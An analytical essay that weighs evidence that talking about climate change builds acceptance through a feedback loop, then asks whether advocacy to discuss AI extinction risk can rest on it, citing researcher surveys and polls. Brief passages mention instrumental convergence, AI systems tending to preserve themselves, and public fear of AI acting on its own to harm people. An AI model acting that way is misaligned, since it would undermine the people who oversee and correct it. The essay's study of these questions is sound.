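If perceived consensus influences belief, lowering it should weaken belief. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan 2025) reports two experiments in which a team that included van der Linden tested this with a fabricated petition. In the petition, thousands of scientists appeared to reject human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, 755 Americans either saw the petition or did a neutral task. The petition lowered estimates of the consensus, belief that humans cause climate change, concern about it and support for action.

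The smaller experiment, with 207 people, gave less consistent results. Everyone first read an accurate consensus message, and some then saw the misinformation. That group's estimates of the consensus fell, and their belief that climate change is happening fell by less. The effects on later steps in the chain varied in strength, and not all were significant. Van der Linden told Dolan that it is less predictable which beliefs or emotions misinformation will change. Across the experiments, perceived consensus was both raised and lowered, and belief tended to follow, which is good evidence for the step from perceived consensus to belief.

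They also give a reason to worry about who does the talking. When Rode and colleagues pooled messages designed to make people doubt climate change, the average effect was −0.29, more than three times the size of the 0.08 for messages on the other side. Suppose, very generously, that every climate conversation works like one of these messages. Conversation would then do more harm than good to acceptance once the sceptical share passed

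$$\frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.29} \approx 22\%$$

In the survey by Latkin and colleagues, 6% of the conversations Americans described were dismissive of climate change, which would leave an average effect of about 0.06. Among Republicans the share was 16%, which would leave 0.02. Many conversations contain no argument for either side, so these averages are only illustrative. But a campaign that got everyone to talk would also get more sceptics to talk, and their remarks may have more influence than those of the campaign's supporters.

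### Trials in which people talk

The closest thing to a trial of climate conversation took place in middle schools in coastal North Carolina. Researchers randomly assigned science teachers to teach either a new climate curriculum or their usual lessons. The new curriculum had classroom activities about wildlife and climate, an outdoor project, and an interview that children conducted with their parents. The researchers surveyed the children, aged 10 to 14, and their parents at the start and end of the school year.

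According to Scientific American, the children asked questions such as whether their parents had seen the weather change or the sea level rise. The researchers left climate change out of the interview to make it more ideologically neutral.

Parents rated their concern on a scale from −8 to +8. Concern rose by 4.29 points more among parents whose children had taken the curriculum than among the others, a difference of about a quarter of the scale. Fathers and conservatives showed the largest gains. The 97% message, by comparison, changed worry by less than 2% of its scale.

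This effect is so much larger than any other in the field that it deserves some suspicion. Of the 26 teachers who signed up, only 15 stayed for both years, and fewer than half of the eligible households returned usable surveys. All the teachers taught the new curriculum in the second year, so there was no control group that year. The researchers adjusted for differences between the years, but that is a weaker safeguard than random assignment.

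Even at face value, the result shows the combined effect on parents of having a child who was learning about the climate at school, being interviewed, and being invited to see the outdoor project. Parents' concern rose more in families that discussed climate change more, but families chose how much to discuss it, so this comparison is no better than the ones in the surveys. To isolate the effect of conversation, the experiment would have needed a third group of children who took the same lessons without the interview.

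The trial also measured concern, not perceived consensus, so it did not directly test the loop that Goldberg and colleagues proposed. If the interviews did contribute to parents' concern, they probably did so without teaching parents what scientists think, which would fit the separate link between talk and worry in the 2015 panel.

*Novel approach to delivering pro-environmental messages significantly shifts norms and motivation* found that children are not more effective spokespeople than adults. This makes it less likely that the North Carolina result came from parents listening to the message because a child delivered it, although a parent may well respond differently to their own daughter.

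Evidence that discussion has lasting effects is less encouraging for adults. In their review, Mendy and colleagues describe an intervention that combined group deliberation with scenarios of what climate change would do. Participants' scepticism weakened and changed in kind, but a year later the sceptics had returned to their original position. As in the schools, people received information along with the discussion, so the early improvement can't be attributed to discussion alone. But even the two together did not produce a lasting change, which matters because a feedback loop needs each change to last at least until the next conversation.

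Nobody seems to have published the simplest trial, in which researchers would ask a random half of a sample to bring up climate change with family or friends, then survey everyone some weeks later. Only this experiment would test the advice to start talking. Without it, the main estimate of how much talking raises perceived consensus is still the 0.080 from the 2015 panel.

### What gets people talking

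In 1974, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence, the theory that silence on a topic persists because people expect others to disagree with them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication*, cites a meta-analysis of 66 studies in which people spoke up more readily when they thought others agreed with them. The link was strongest when they were talking to family, friends or neighbours.

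Geiger and Swim (2016), in *Climate of silence*, found in two studies that people concerned about climate change stay silent partly because they misjudge other people's opinions. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites a survey of more than 6,000 adults in which 80% to 90% of Americans underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change or supported major policies to limit it.

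Such associations could run either way, and finding out which takes an experiment. Sandra Geiger (not the Geiger of *Climate of silence*) and her colleagues ran one with more than 3,500 people in 11 countries, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots accepted human-caused climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers told participants the true figures and measured, among other things, whether they became more willing to express their opinions on the subject, but the strategy was "not very effective".

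This result counts against the idea that silence persists because people misjudge the majority, but they may still stay silent because they misjudge their own family and friends. A Brazilian who learns what most Brazilians think learns little about the people close to her, and the perceived norms of family and friends best predicted climate talk in the American surveys. An experiment that corrected beliefs about them might work better, though it would be much harder to run. People may also not talk about climate change simply because it doesn't come up, as many Americans told Latkin and colleagues.

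Practice may help more than information. According to its title, a paper led by the psychologist Nathaniel Geiger found that civic discussion increases self-efficacy, or people's confidence that they can do something, and reduces the discomfort they forecast in future conversations (listed in Geiger, 2025). If one conversation makes the next easier, talk could lead to more talk without anybody changing their mind about the climate. This would be hard to distinguish in surveys from the loop between talking and worrying, though the difference might not matter to a campaigner. An earlier study by Geiger, Swim and Fraser (2017) is often cited on the same topic, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes its finding as a correlation between discussing climate change and feeling able to do something about it.

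One experimental result supports the view that worry comes first. In the 63-country experiment, an exercise designed to provoke negative emotions about climate change increased the sharing of climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other exercise. Sharing a post is easier than bringing up climate change with family or friends, and the researchers measured sharing immediately after the exercise. Still, the effect was large by the standards of this research, and it came from alarm rather than from facts about scientists.

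No experiment seems to have tested the half of the loop that runs from perceived consensus to talk. This is surprising because researchers have given thousands of people the consensus message and could easily have asked them a month later how often they had discussed global warming. If the panel's coefficient of 0.100 is right, and if people's estimates of the consensus stayed as high as the message first pushed them, the 2019 message should have raised talk by about 0.07 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 3,000 people in each group, and the 2019 experiment had 3,150 participants.

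### The loop step by step

No experiment has tested the whole loop. Such an experiment would assign people to talk about climate change, then measure whether the consensus they perceive changes and whether that change leads them to talk more.

| Step | Tested by random assignment? | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus message to perceived consensus | Yes, many times | Up | 13 to 16 percentage points in the US; 0.47 standard deviations in 27 countries |
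| Perceived consensus to belief and worry | Partly: experiments assign the message, not the change in estimate | Up | About 0.09 standard deviations per message in the US; 0.05 for worry in 27 countries |
| Talk to perceived consensus | No | Unknown | Only the panel estimate, 0.080 |
| Talk to worry | Only together with teaching | Up | 4.29 points on a 17-point scale for the whole curriculum |
| Perceived consensus to talk | No | Unknown | Only the panel estimate, 0.100 |
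| Perceived public opinion to willingness to talk | Tested in 11 countries | Little change | "Not very effective" |
| Negative emotion to sharing online | Yes | Up | About 12% |

Even with every row filled in, multiplying the effect sizes together could badly misstate the strength of the loop, because the people who respond at one step may not be the people who respond at the next. The consensus message raises estimates of scientific agreement most among conservatives, and conservative Republicans are among the least likely Americans to discuss global warming with anyone. If a higher estimate makes only liberals talk more, and liberals already know that scientists agree, then both steps could have real average effects while almost nobody goes through both. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same people through every step.

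## How large the loop is and whether it passes between people

If both 2019 coefficients are causal, talk raises perceived consensus (0.080) and perceived consensus raises talk (0.100). Even then, the value of advising people to start talking depends on how large these effects are and whether they reach anyone besides the person who takes the advice.

### From coefficients to percentage points

In the 2015 panel, van der Linden and colleagues found that perceived consensus had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. One standard deviation more talk in March, which is a little less than one step on the talk scale, therefore predicts an estimate of the consensus about 1.9 points higher in October.

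The average estimate in the panel rose by 2.7 points over the same seven months, from 64.7% to 67.4%. For talk alone to produce that rise, the average American would have had to start about 1.3 steps higher on the talk scale. Even the full distance from "never" to "often" corresponds to only about 6 points, and the average estimate in March was 32 points short of 97%.

The effect in the other half of the loop is just as small. Someone who learned the true figure, raising their estimate from 65% to 97%, would later move up the talk scale by about an eighth of a step. If eight people learned it, one might go from talking rarely to occasionally.

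Among the 1,028 published cross-lagged effects that Orth and colleagues collected, 0.08 falls at the 55th percentile and 0.10 at the 65th. These percentiles only rank the effects against other published ones, so a campaigner can't use them to judge whether 1.9 points is worth the effort.

Small effects can matter if they accumulate. According to *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining single events but "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run". Primbs et al. (2022) warn that a similar defence of small effects, if accepted uncritically, could justify calling any effect important. For climate talk, the theory specifies how effects would accumulate, and the two coefficients give a rough estimate of how much, so we don't have to simply assume accumulation.

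### The loop gain

If a campaign raises someone's talk by one standard deviation, their perceived consensus is 0.080 standard deviations higher seven months later. Seven months after that, their talk is higher by

$$0.080 \times 0.100 = 0.008$$

This is the loop gain for one round trip, the share of the original rise that comes back as further talk. If 1,000 people each moved one step up the talk scale, the loop would add eight more steps in total across the group after 14 months.

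That figure is probably too low, because it counts each effect only once. People who start talking more may continue for a while, and people who learn about the consensus may remember it, so the effects can accumulate from wave to wave. Let *b* be the effect of talk on perceived consensus (0.080) and *c* the effect of perceived consensus on talk (0.100). Let *a* be the share of a rise in talk that lasts from one wave to the next, and *d* the corresponding share for perceived consensus.

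A lasting rise of one unit in talk adds *b* to perceived consensus at every wave. A share *d* of each addition is left at the next wave, *d*² at the one after, and so on, which sums to *b*/(1 − *d*). By the same reasoning, a lasting rise of one unit in perceived consensus eventually adds *c*/(1 − *a*) to talk. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{gain} = \frac{bc}{(1-a)(1-d)}$$

With illustrative values of 0.6 for both *a* and *d*, the gain is 0.008/0.16, or 0.05. With 0.8 it is 0.008/0.04, or 0.20.

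The extra talk that the loop produces can go through the loop again. At a gain of 0.20, the first trip adds 20% of the original rise in talk, the second 4%, and the third 0.8%, and these additions approach a total of 25%. For any gain *g* below 1, the total rise, including the original, levels off at 1/(1 − *g*) times the original. At a gain of 1 or more, each trip would add at least as much as the one before, and talk would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as people running out of things to say.

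The table shows how much extra talk the loop would eventually add to a lasting push. The last two columns repeat the calculation with both coefficients at the bottom and then at the top of their published confidence intervals.

| Share lasting from wave to wave (*a* and *d*) | Gain | Extra talk, published estimates | Extra talk, low ends | Extra talk, high ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |
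| 0.6 | 0.05 | 5% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 25% | 3% | 104% |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 400% | 14% | No limit |

The result depends heavily on how much of a rise in talk and in perceived consensus lasts from one wave to the next. At the published estimates, the gain would reach 1 if about 91% of each rise lasted. That much persistence would be remarkable for a habit as occasional as discussing global warming.

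The extra talk would also arrive slowly. Suppose a campaign applies the same pressure at every wave and 80% of each rise lasts. After three years, the loop has added talk equal to only about 1% of what the campaign will eventually achieve by itself. That figure rises to about 7% after six years and 15% after ten, and eventually reaches 25%. A funder who judged the campaign after two or three years would see almost none of the loop's effect.

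Panel data tend to overstate the persistence that matters here, because lasting differences between people count towards it. In the earlier example with a 60% stable share, answers correlated at 0.60 across the waves, but no temporary rise lasted until the second wave. The right value for both *a* and *d* in that example is zero, which brings the gain back down to 0.008.

Surveys from the year of the papal encyclical give a rough idea of how long a real rise in talk lasts. By October 2015, talk had risen nine points to 35%. *Public Attitudes about Climate Change and Clean Energy* (Maibach, 2016) put it at 31% the following March, so a little over half of the rise remained after five months. At that rate, about 44% would remain after seven months, and if perceived consensus faded equally fast, the gain would be about 0.03. Each survey has a margin of error of three points, so the true figure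 could be quite different, but nothing here suggests a gain near 1.

### The national record since 2008

If talking about climate change led people to talk about it much more, such talk should have increased since researchers began measuring it. The figures below are from selected surveys. Those up to 2016 come from Maibach, and those for 2026 come from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University.

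| Survey | Discuss it at least occasionally | At least somewhat worried | Very worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 40% | 62% | 16% |
| January 2010 | 34% | 49% | 11% |
| May 2011 | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| November 2013 | 27% | 54% | 15% |
| March 2015 | 26% | 52% | 11% |
| October 2015 | 35% | 57% | 16% |
| March 2016 | 31% | 58% | 16% |
| April 2026 | 31% | 66% | 29% |

Talk has never returned to its level of November 2008 in any of the figures here. It recovered to 36% in 2017, according to Ballew and colleagues, and Kluger cites a survey that put it at 35% in 2021. By April 2026 it was back to 31%. (The November 2025 survey offered different answers, such as "a few times a month", so it can't be added to the series.)

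The last two rows of the table count against the idea that worry and talk strongly drive each other. Between March 2016 and April 2026, the share of Americans who were very worried about global warming rose from 16% to 29%, but the share who talked about it at least occasionally did not change. The share who heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month was 18% in 2016 and 17% in 2026. Something else may have reduced talk enough to cancel any increase from the extra worry.

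Awareness of the consensus is a closer test of the loop. Ballew and colleagues report that the share of Americans who understood that most scientists think global warming is happening rose from 33% in 2010 to 53% in 2017. This is the coarser of the two questions about scientists, but if the underlying views follow a bell curve, the rise amounts to about half a standard deviation. With a coefficient of 0.100, the share who talk at least occasionally should then have risen by about 2 points if the effect does not build up from wave to wave, by about 5 if 60% of each rise in talk lasts, and by up to 10 if 80% lasts. The share actually rose from 34% or 35% to 36%.

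So the national record fits a weak loop, in which effects fade quickly and feed back little, no better than it fits no loop at all. It counts against the idea that a few conversations could set off a chain reaction, since several sizeable rises in worry, awareness and talk have faded without starting one.

Outside events explain the ups and downs in talk better. Ballew and colleagues attribute the drop in public understanding between 2008 and 2011 to messages from political leaders during the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party. Talk fell by ten points over the same years. The rise in talk in 2015 coincided with the papal encyclical. More recently, the share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in 2021–22 to 39% in April 2026, and the share who heard people they knew talk about it at least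 once a month fell from 25% to 17%. Falling coverage may have left people with less to talk about, but editors may also have cut coverage because they noticed readers losing interest.

In CleanTechnica's *Why No One Is Talking About Climate Change, In 6 Charts* (2016), David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, suggested that people seldom discuss the climate because no regular events bring it into public conversation and because they have no clear idea what they can each do about it. Gun violence returns to the news with every mass shooting, but reporters often fail to connect a heatwave or drought to global warming. Karpf did not regard this as a spiral of silence. He thought a campaign that got people talking for a month would have little lasting effect unless something kept bringing the subject back into the news.

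A feedback loop would magnify a fall in talk by the same factor as a rise. If the news coverage that prompts conversations declines, people talk less, learn less about the consensus and so have less reason to talk. Whether the loop is "proclimate" in a given year depends on whether events increase or reduce talk.

### One side of every conversation

The word "social" in "proclimate social feedback loop" suggests that acceptance passes from one person to another. But Goldberg and colleagues asked respondents only about themselves, and did not survey the friends and relatives those respondents talked with.

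The panel recorded respondents' answers but not those of the people they talked to, so it can't show how a conversation affected both people. A respondent who often discussed global warming in March and gave a higher estimate in October might have learned the figure from her brother. She might equally have looked it up to win an argument with him, and he may then have learned something too or become more set in his view.

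Goldberg and colleagues suggest encouraging people who are engaged with climate change to discuss it with less-engaged friends and family. Such a campaign aims to change the listeners, but the 0.080 coefficient describes people who themselves report discussing global warming, whether they mostly spoke or mostly listened. If those people learned by listening, the coefficient may be a fair guide to what a less-engaged relative would gain, but if they learned by preparing to speak, the relative might gain nothing.

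The loop could also be stronger across a country than within one person. When learning about the consensus leads one person to start more conversations, their friends end up talking more too, and the coefficient of 0.100 doesn't count the friends' extra talk. If every extra conversation drew in one friend who would otherwise have stayed silent, a nationwide rise in perceived consensus could raise talk by up to twice as much. At that upper limit, with 80% of each rise lasting, the gain would be 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the loop would add 67% to a lasting push instead of 25%. However, the flat national record makes it doubtful that the loop is this strong.

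### What couples know about each other

Matthew Goldberg and other researchers later surveyed both partners in 758 couples for *Perceptions and correspondence of climate change beliefs and behavior among romantic couples*. Each person answered questions about their own climate beliefs and behaviour and about their partner's. The researchers could then compare what a woman thought her husband believed with what he said he believed. They could also test whether her guess followed his answer or whether she was projecting, the psychologists' term for basing a guess about someone else's views on one's own.

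The Daily Beast's *The One Political Issue Couples Ignore* reports that some people had misconceptions about their partner's views on the climate, especially in couples who did not talk about it. This fits the idea that conversation passes information between people, at least about their own views. A husband who doesn't know that his wife is worried can hardly be influenced by her worry. The researchers also took their findings to mean that many very concerned people have a less engaged partner, which would give them someone to talk to at home.

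The study surveyed the couples only once, so it cannot show whether talking made partners' beliefs more alike. Partners who agree may have chosen each other partly for their politics, or they may watch the same news. The link between talking and accurately knowing a partner's view could also run the other way, because people who already know that their partner agrees with them have less reason to avoid the subject.

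The misconceptions also cast some doubt on other research about social influence. In the American surveys, perceived norms among family and friends best predicted talk. *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage* similarly found that each extra point on a 13-point range of perceived support among friends went with 27% higher odds of being willing to talk to friends about the climate. Both findings rely on respondents' judgments of what other people think. If people misjudge even their spouses, their answers about friends may partly reflect their own concern, and a link between their own concern and talk would then look like social influence.

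Asking the friends would settle this, but few studies have done so. *The Relationship between Social Norms* cites a systematic review that called for more research on how people's social networks influence their climate behaviour. The North Carolina school trial did survey both children and parents, but it can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the lessons.

A better test would survey pairs of friends or partners at least three times. Suppose Anna puts the scientific consensus at 90% and her husband Ben puts it at 50%. If talk passes acceptance between people, Ben's estimate should later move towards 90%, and estimates like his should move further in couples who discuss the climate than in couples who don't. Researchers could make the comparison much stronger by randomly choosing half of the couples and asking the partner with the higher estimate to raise the subject.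 This would also account for shared news and for partners who were alike from the start.

Even a clear result would not be enough to establish the loop, because Ben can influence Anna too. If they talk and meet in the middle at 70%, each has moved the other by 20 points, but their average is unchanged. Conversation raises acceptance across a country only if people like Anna influence people like Ben more than the reverse. In November 2025, 40% of Americans told the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University that most or all of their friends shared their views on global warming. In those circles, people like Anna may mostly be talking to people who already agree with them.

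## What the climate studies can support for talk about AI catastrophe

Several organisations that campaign against superhuman AI ask supporters to discuss the danger with people they know. PauseAI's *Take action* includes the suggestion "Talk to people in your life about this". The Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* gives similar advice: "Tell your family and friends about the urgent need for action." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups to warn about AI, makes this its main request to many readers of its *Take Action*: "Start conversations with others about these risks". ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), asks supporters in *How You Can Help* to inform everyone, "from friends and family to lawmakers and world leaders".

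Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also favour speaking openly about extinction. But in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* they are mainly concerned with public debate and government officials, not families.

None of this advice seems to come from research on climate conversations. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute cite none in their appeals, and neither does ControlAI in its guide to such conversations, ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public*. The guide does mention climate change, but as an analogy to offer the listener, another case of people developing powerful technologies without understanding their effects. So these groups do not rely on the proclimate social feedback loop. Someone who has read about the loop might still use it to defend their advice, with an argument like this:

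1. Talking about climate change raises acceptance of climate science.
2. It does so through a process that would work for other subjects.
3. Talking about AI catastrophe would therefore lead more people to accept that the risk is serious.
4. It would be good if more people accepted this.

The premise about climate talk is plausible but unproven. It rests mainly on the coefficient of 0.080 from the 2015 panel, and no trial supports it. Even if it is true, the rest of the argument depends on why climate talk works.

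### Which parts of the process are general

Much of what might happen in a climate conversation doesn't depend on the topic and would also apply to AI. People listen to friends they trust, they persuade themselves while explaining something, and a first conversation can make the next one less awkward. The separate link between talk and worry in the 2015 panel suggests that talk may also spread concern without teaching anyone what scientists think.

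Friends may have an advantage over the usual messengers on AI. ControlAI advises supporters to quote the heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are marketing their products, while about half thought the warnings were sincere. Friends have nothing to sell, but they lose some of this advantage if their main evidence is a quotation from a chief executive.

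Other parts of the process apply less well to AI. About a third of the climate conversations that Latkin and colleagues collected were about changing or extreme weather, which people can see for themselves. Nobody can see a milder version of an AI catastrophe in the same way. Wilson writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that friends and family who use chatbots only occasionally are hard to persuade, because the danger sounds like science fiction to them. ControlAI warns of the same problem in its guide.

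The biggest difference between the climate and AI cases is in how talking might lead to worrying. Goldberg and colleagues' explanation is that people who talk about climate change learn of a finding that nearly all climate scientists share. Whether talking about AI could have a similar effect depends on what AI researchers think.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

The most widely used figures come from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities.

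These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced greatly since then, but they remain the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, uses them as its human benchmark.

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of those invited responded (2,778 people), so people with strong views could have influenced the results, though AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. The survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes with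 four different wordings, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

A team at University College London avoided leading questions by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% prioritized existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the same survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse, according to Tech Brew (2025), which dates the fieldwork to summer 2024.

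The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which she considers almost certain. But their findings would give very different impressions in a conversation. Someone could truthfully say that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, or that hardly any name it as their main worry.

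Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as preserving themselves. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and if so, it could shrink as more researchers learn about them. But the best-known experts still disagree despite knowing the arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published P(doom) estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy.

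Researchers agree more about what to do than about the odds. In Field's survey, 78% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although with 111 respondents that figure could easily be off by eight points. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Signing was voluntary, so the number of signatories does not show what share of employees agree, and the statement gives no probability of extinction.

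Some advocates go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. It cites a survey in which 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. It is disturbing that so many experts are this worried, but 38% is not a consensus. The claim is easier to defend if it means only that the risk deserves attention, which a large majority in Field accepted.

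### What a conversation would convey

The climate consensus message works because most Americans underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so almost anyone who learns the true figure will raise their estimate. But with AI, the effect of accurate information depends on what the listener believed before.

In the September 2026 poll, 17% of Americans said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and another 20% called the risk "significant". Many of these people presumably put the probability above 5%, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, and might well feel relieved if a friend told them that figure.

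Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in ten people put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% and six put it at 1%, for an average of 20.6%. Each person then hears an estimate of 5% in conversation and moves a tenth of the way towards it. The people at 1% become slightly more concerned, the people at 50% become less concerned, and the average falls to 19%. More conversation would bring the public closer to the typical researcher's estimate, but it would lower acceptance of the risk.

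People who talk about AI catastrophe will more often quote famous names than a median. The median of the eleven estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is about 20%, four times the survey median. In the invented example, hearing 20% would leave the average almost unchanged. Recent news could push the average higher. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. When people repeat these numbers, they will probably forget the time limits and conditions first.

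A sceptical listener can cite LeCun's estimate or ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that when 241 AI models were asked the AI Impacts question, their answers were typically about twice the human median.

Even the median by itself can be framed in two ways. A speaker can describe the same survey by saying that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similar at 5% or more, which sounds like a warning, or that half put it at 5% or less, which sounds reassuring. The speaker will probably choose whichever fits their own view. A conversation about the climate consensus leaves less room for this, because 97% sounds nearly unanimous however someone phrases it.

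Advocates could instead talk about questions on which experts' views do differ from the public's in a clear direction. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2028, and the public said 2037. A friend who follows AI could tell someone that experts expect this seven years sooner than the public does, much as they might correct someone's low estimate of the climate consensus. Learning that AI is advancing faster than they expected might make a person more worried, or more hopeful about medicine.

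MIRI advises putting honesty ahead of winning arguments, and it acknowledges that experts predicting the future of AI are largely "flying blind". ControlAI likewise tells supporters in its guide to acknowledge uncertainty. People who follow this advice will tell their friends that experts disagree. That disagreement may be a good reason for caution, just as a bridge should stay closed if its engineers cannot agree on whether it will stand (MIRI makes a similar comparison). But this case for caution relies on an argument about acting under uncertainty, and the climate experiments tested messages that said there was very little.

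Researchers could test whether an argument of that kind works by showing one group the median, another the full spread of estimates, a third the 78% from Field, and a control group nothing. It is not clear whether anyone has done this.

### What the public already thinks

Recent polls suggest that many Americans already have a general sense that AI is dangerous, although PauseAI tells its supporters that the group of people aware of AI risks is still small. In Public First's September 2026 poll of 2,064 adults for *Politico*, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Some of that concern may have been temporary, because the interviews took place within days of Hubinger's warning and a widely reported resignation at Anthropic. But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which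 53% already thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

Other polls from autumn 2026 had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, but they would rather slow development than stop it. Support for stronger measures depends on the question asked. Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of voters backed a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence and pause AI development until safeguards exist. When *Politico*'s pollsters asked people to choose between pausing development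 and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue.

These figures are close to the 66% of Americans who were at least somewhat worried about global warming in April 2026, most of whom rarely or never discussed it. If the same is true of AI, a campaign to get people talking would start with many people already worried but few talking about it. Persuading more people of the danger might then achieve less than advocates hope, because most already accept it.

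No survey series seems to ask Americans how often they discuss AI catastrophe, as the climate series does for global warming. Asking how often they discuss "AI" in general would be a poor substitute, since much of that talk is probably about what chatbots can do. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A useful survey would ask specifically about discussing the danger, and preferably also whether the respondent was worried or dismissive at the time.

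AI also divides Americans less by party than climate change does. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, though Harris voters were already 14 points more supportive of the pause. In December 2022, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans were 57 points apart on whether they discussed global warming at least occasionally. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but people are probably less likely to start a conversation about AI knowing what the other side is supposed to think.

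### Before and after a public event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is perhaps the closest thing to a trial of talk about AI catastrophe. It used a version of the AI Impacts question to survey people before and after a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI.

A survey like this could show whether newcomers to the subject change their estimates more than people who already know it well. The climate evidence suggests they would, because people without settled views seem easiest to influence.

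But the audience was unusually worried to begin with. Before the event, its average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed. People this worried who choose to spend an evening hearing about the risk are a poor guide to what would happen over a family dinner. There was also no comparison group of people who stayed away, and people who answer the same question twice in one evening may change their answer because they feel they should have learned something. Speakers at a public event also prepare what they say, unlike most people talking with friends.

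There also seems to be no panel study of conversations about AI. The argument for talking about AI catastrophe therefore has less direct evidence than the argument for talking about climate change had in 2019.

### The case for talking anyway

A lack of evidence that talking works is not a reason to stay silent. A conversation takes half an hour, and people usually tell friends about things that frighten them without first looking for evidence that it will help. If even a small part of the risk is real and public pressure can reduce it, an effect too small for any survey to detect could still be worth having. MIRI argues that politicians respond to their constituents and are likely to take the issue more seriously if both experts and the public express concern. On this view, talking is meant to make the subject normal enough for a politician to raise, which it can do without changing anyone's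 estimate of expert opinion.

Another reason to talk does not depend on persuasion. People have an interest in hearing about a danger that many AI researchers take seriously, and they can decide for themselves how much to worry. MIRI says that everyone has a right to a say in the development of superintelligence because it will affect everyone. Someone who holds this view would consider a conversation successful if it left a friend better informed, even if the friend was also less alarmed.

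High stakes do not help people choose between talking and doing something else, however. They multiply the value of an hour spent talking to a cousin and an hour spent writing to a lawmaker by the same factor. The choice depends on which reduces the risk more per hour, and nobody has measured that for AI.

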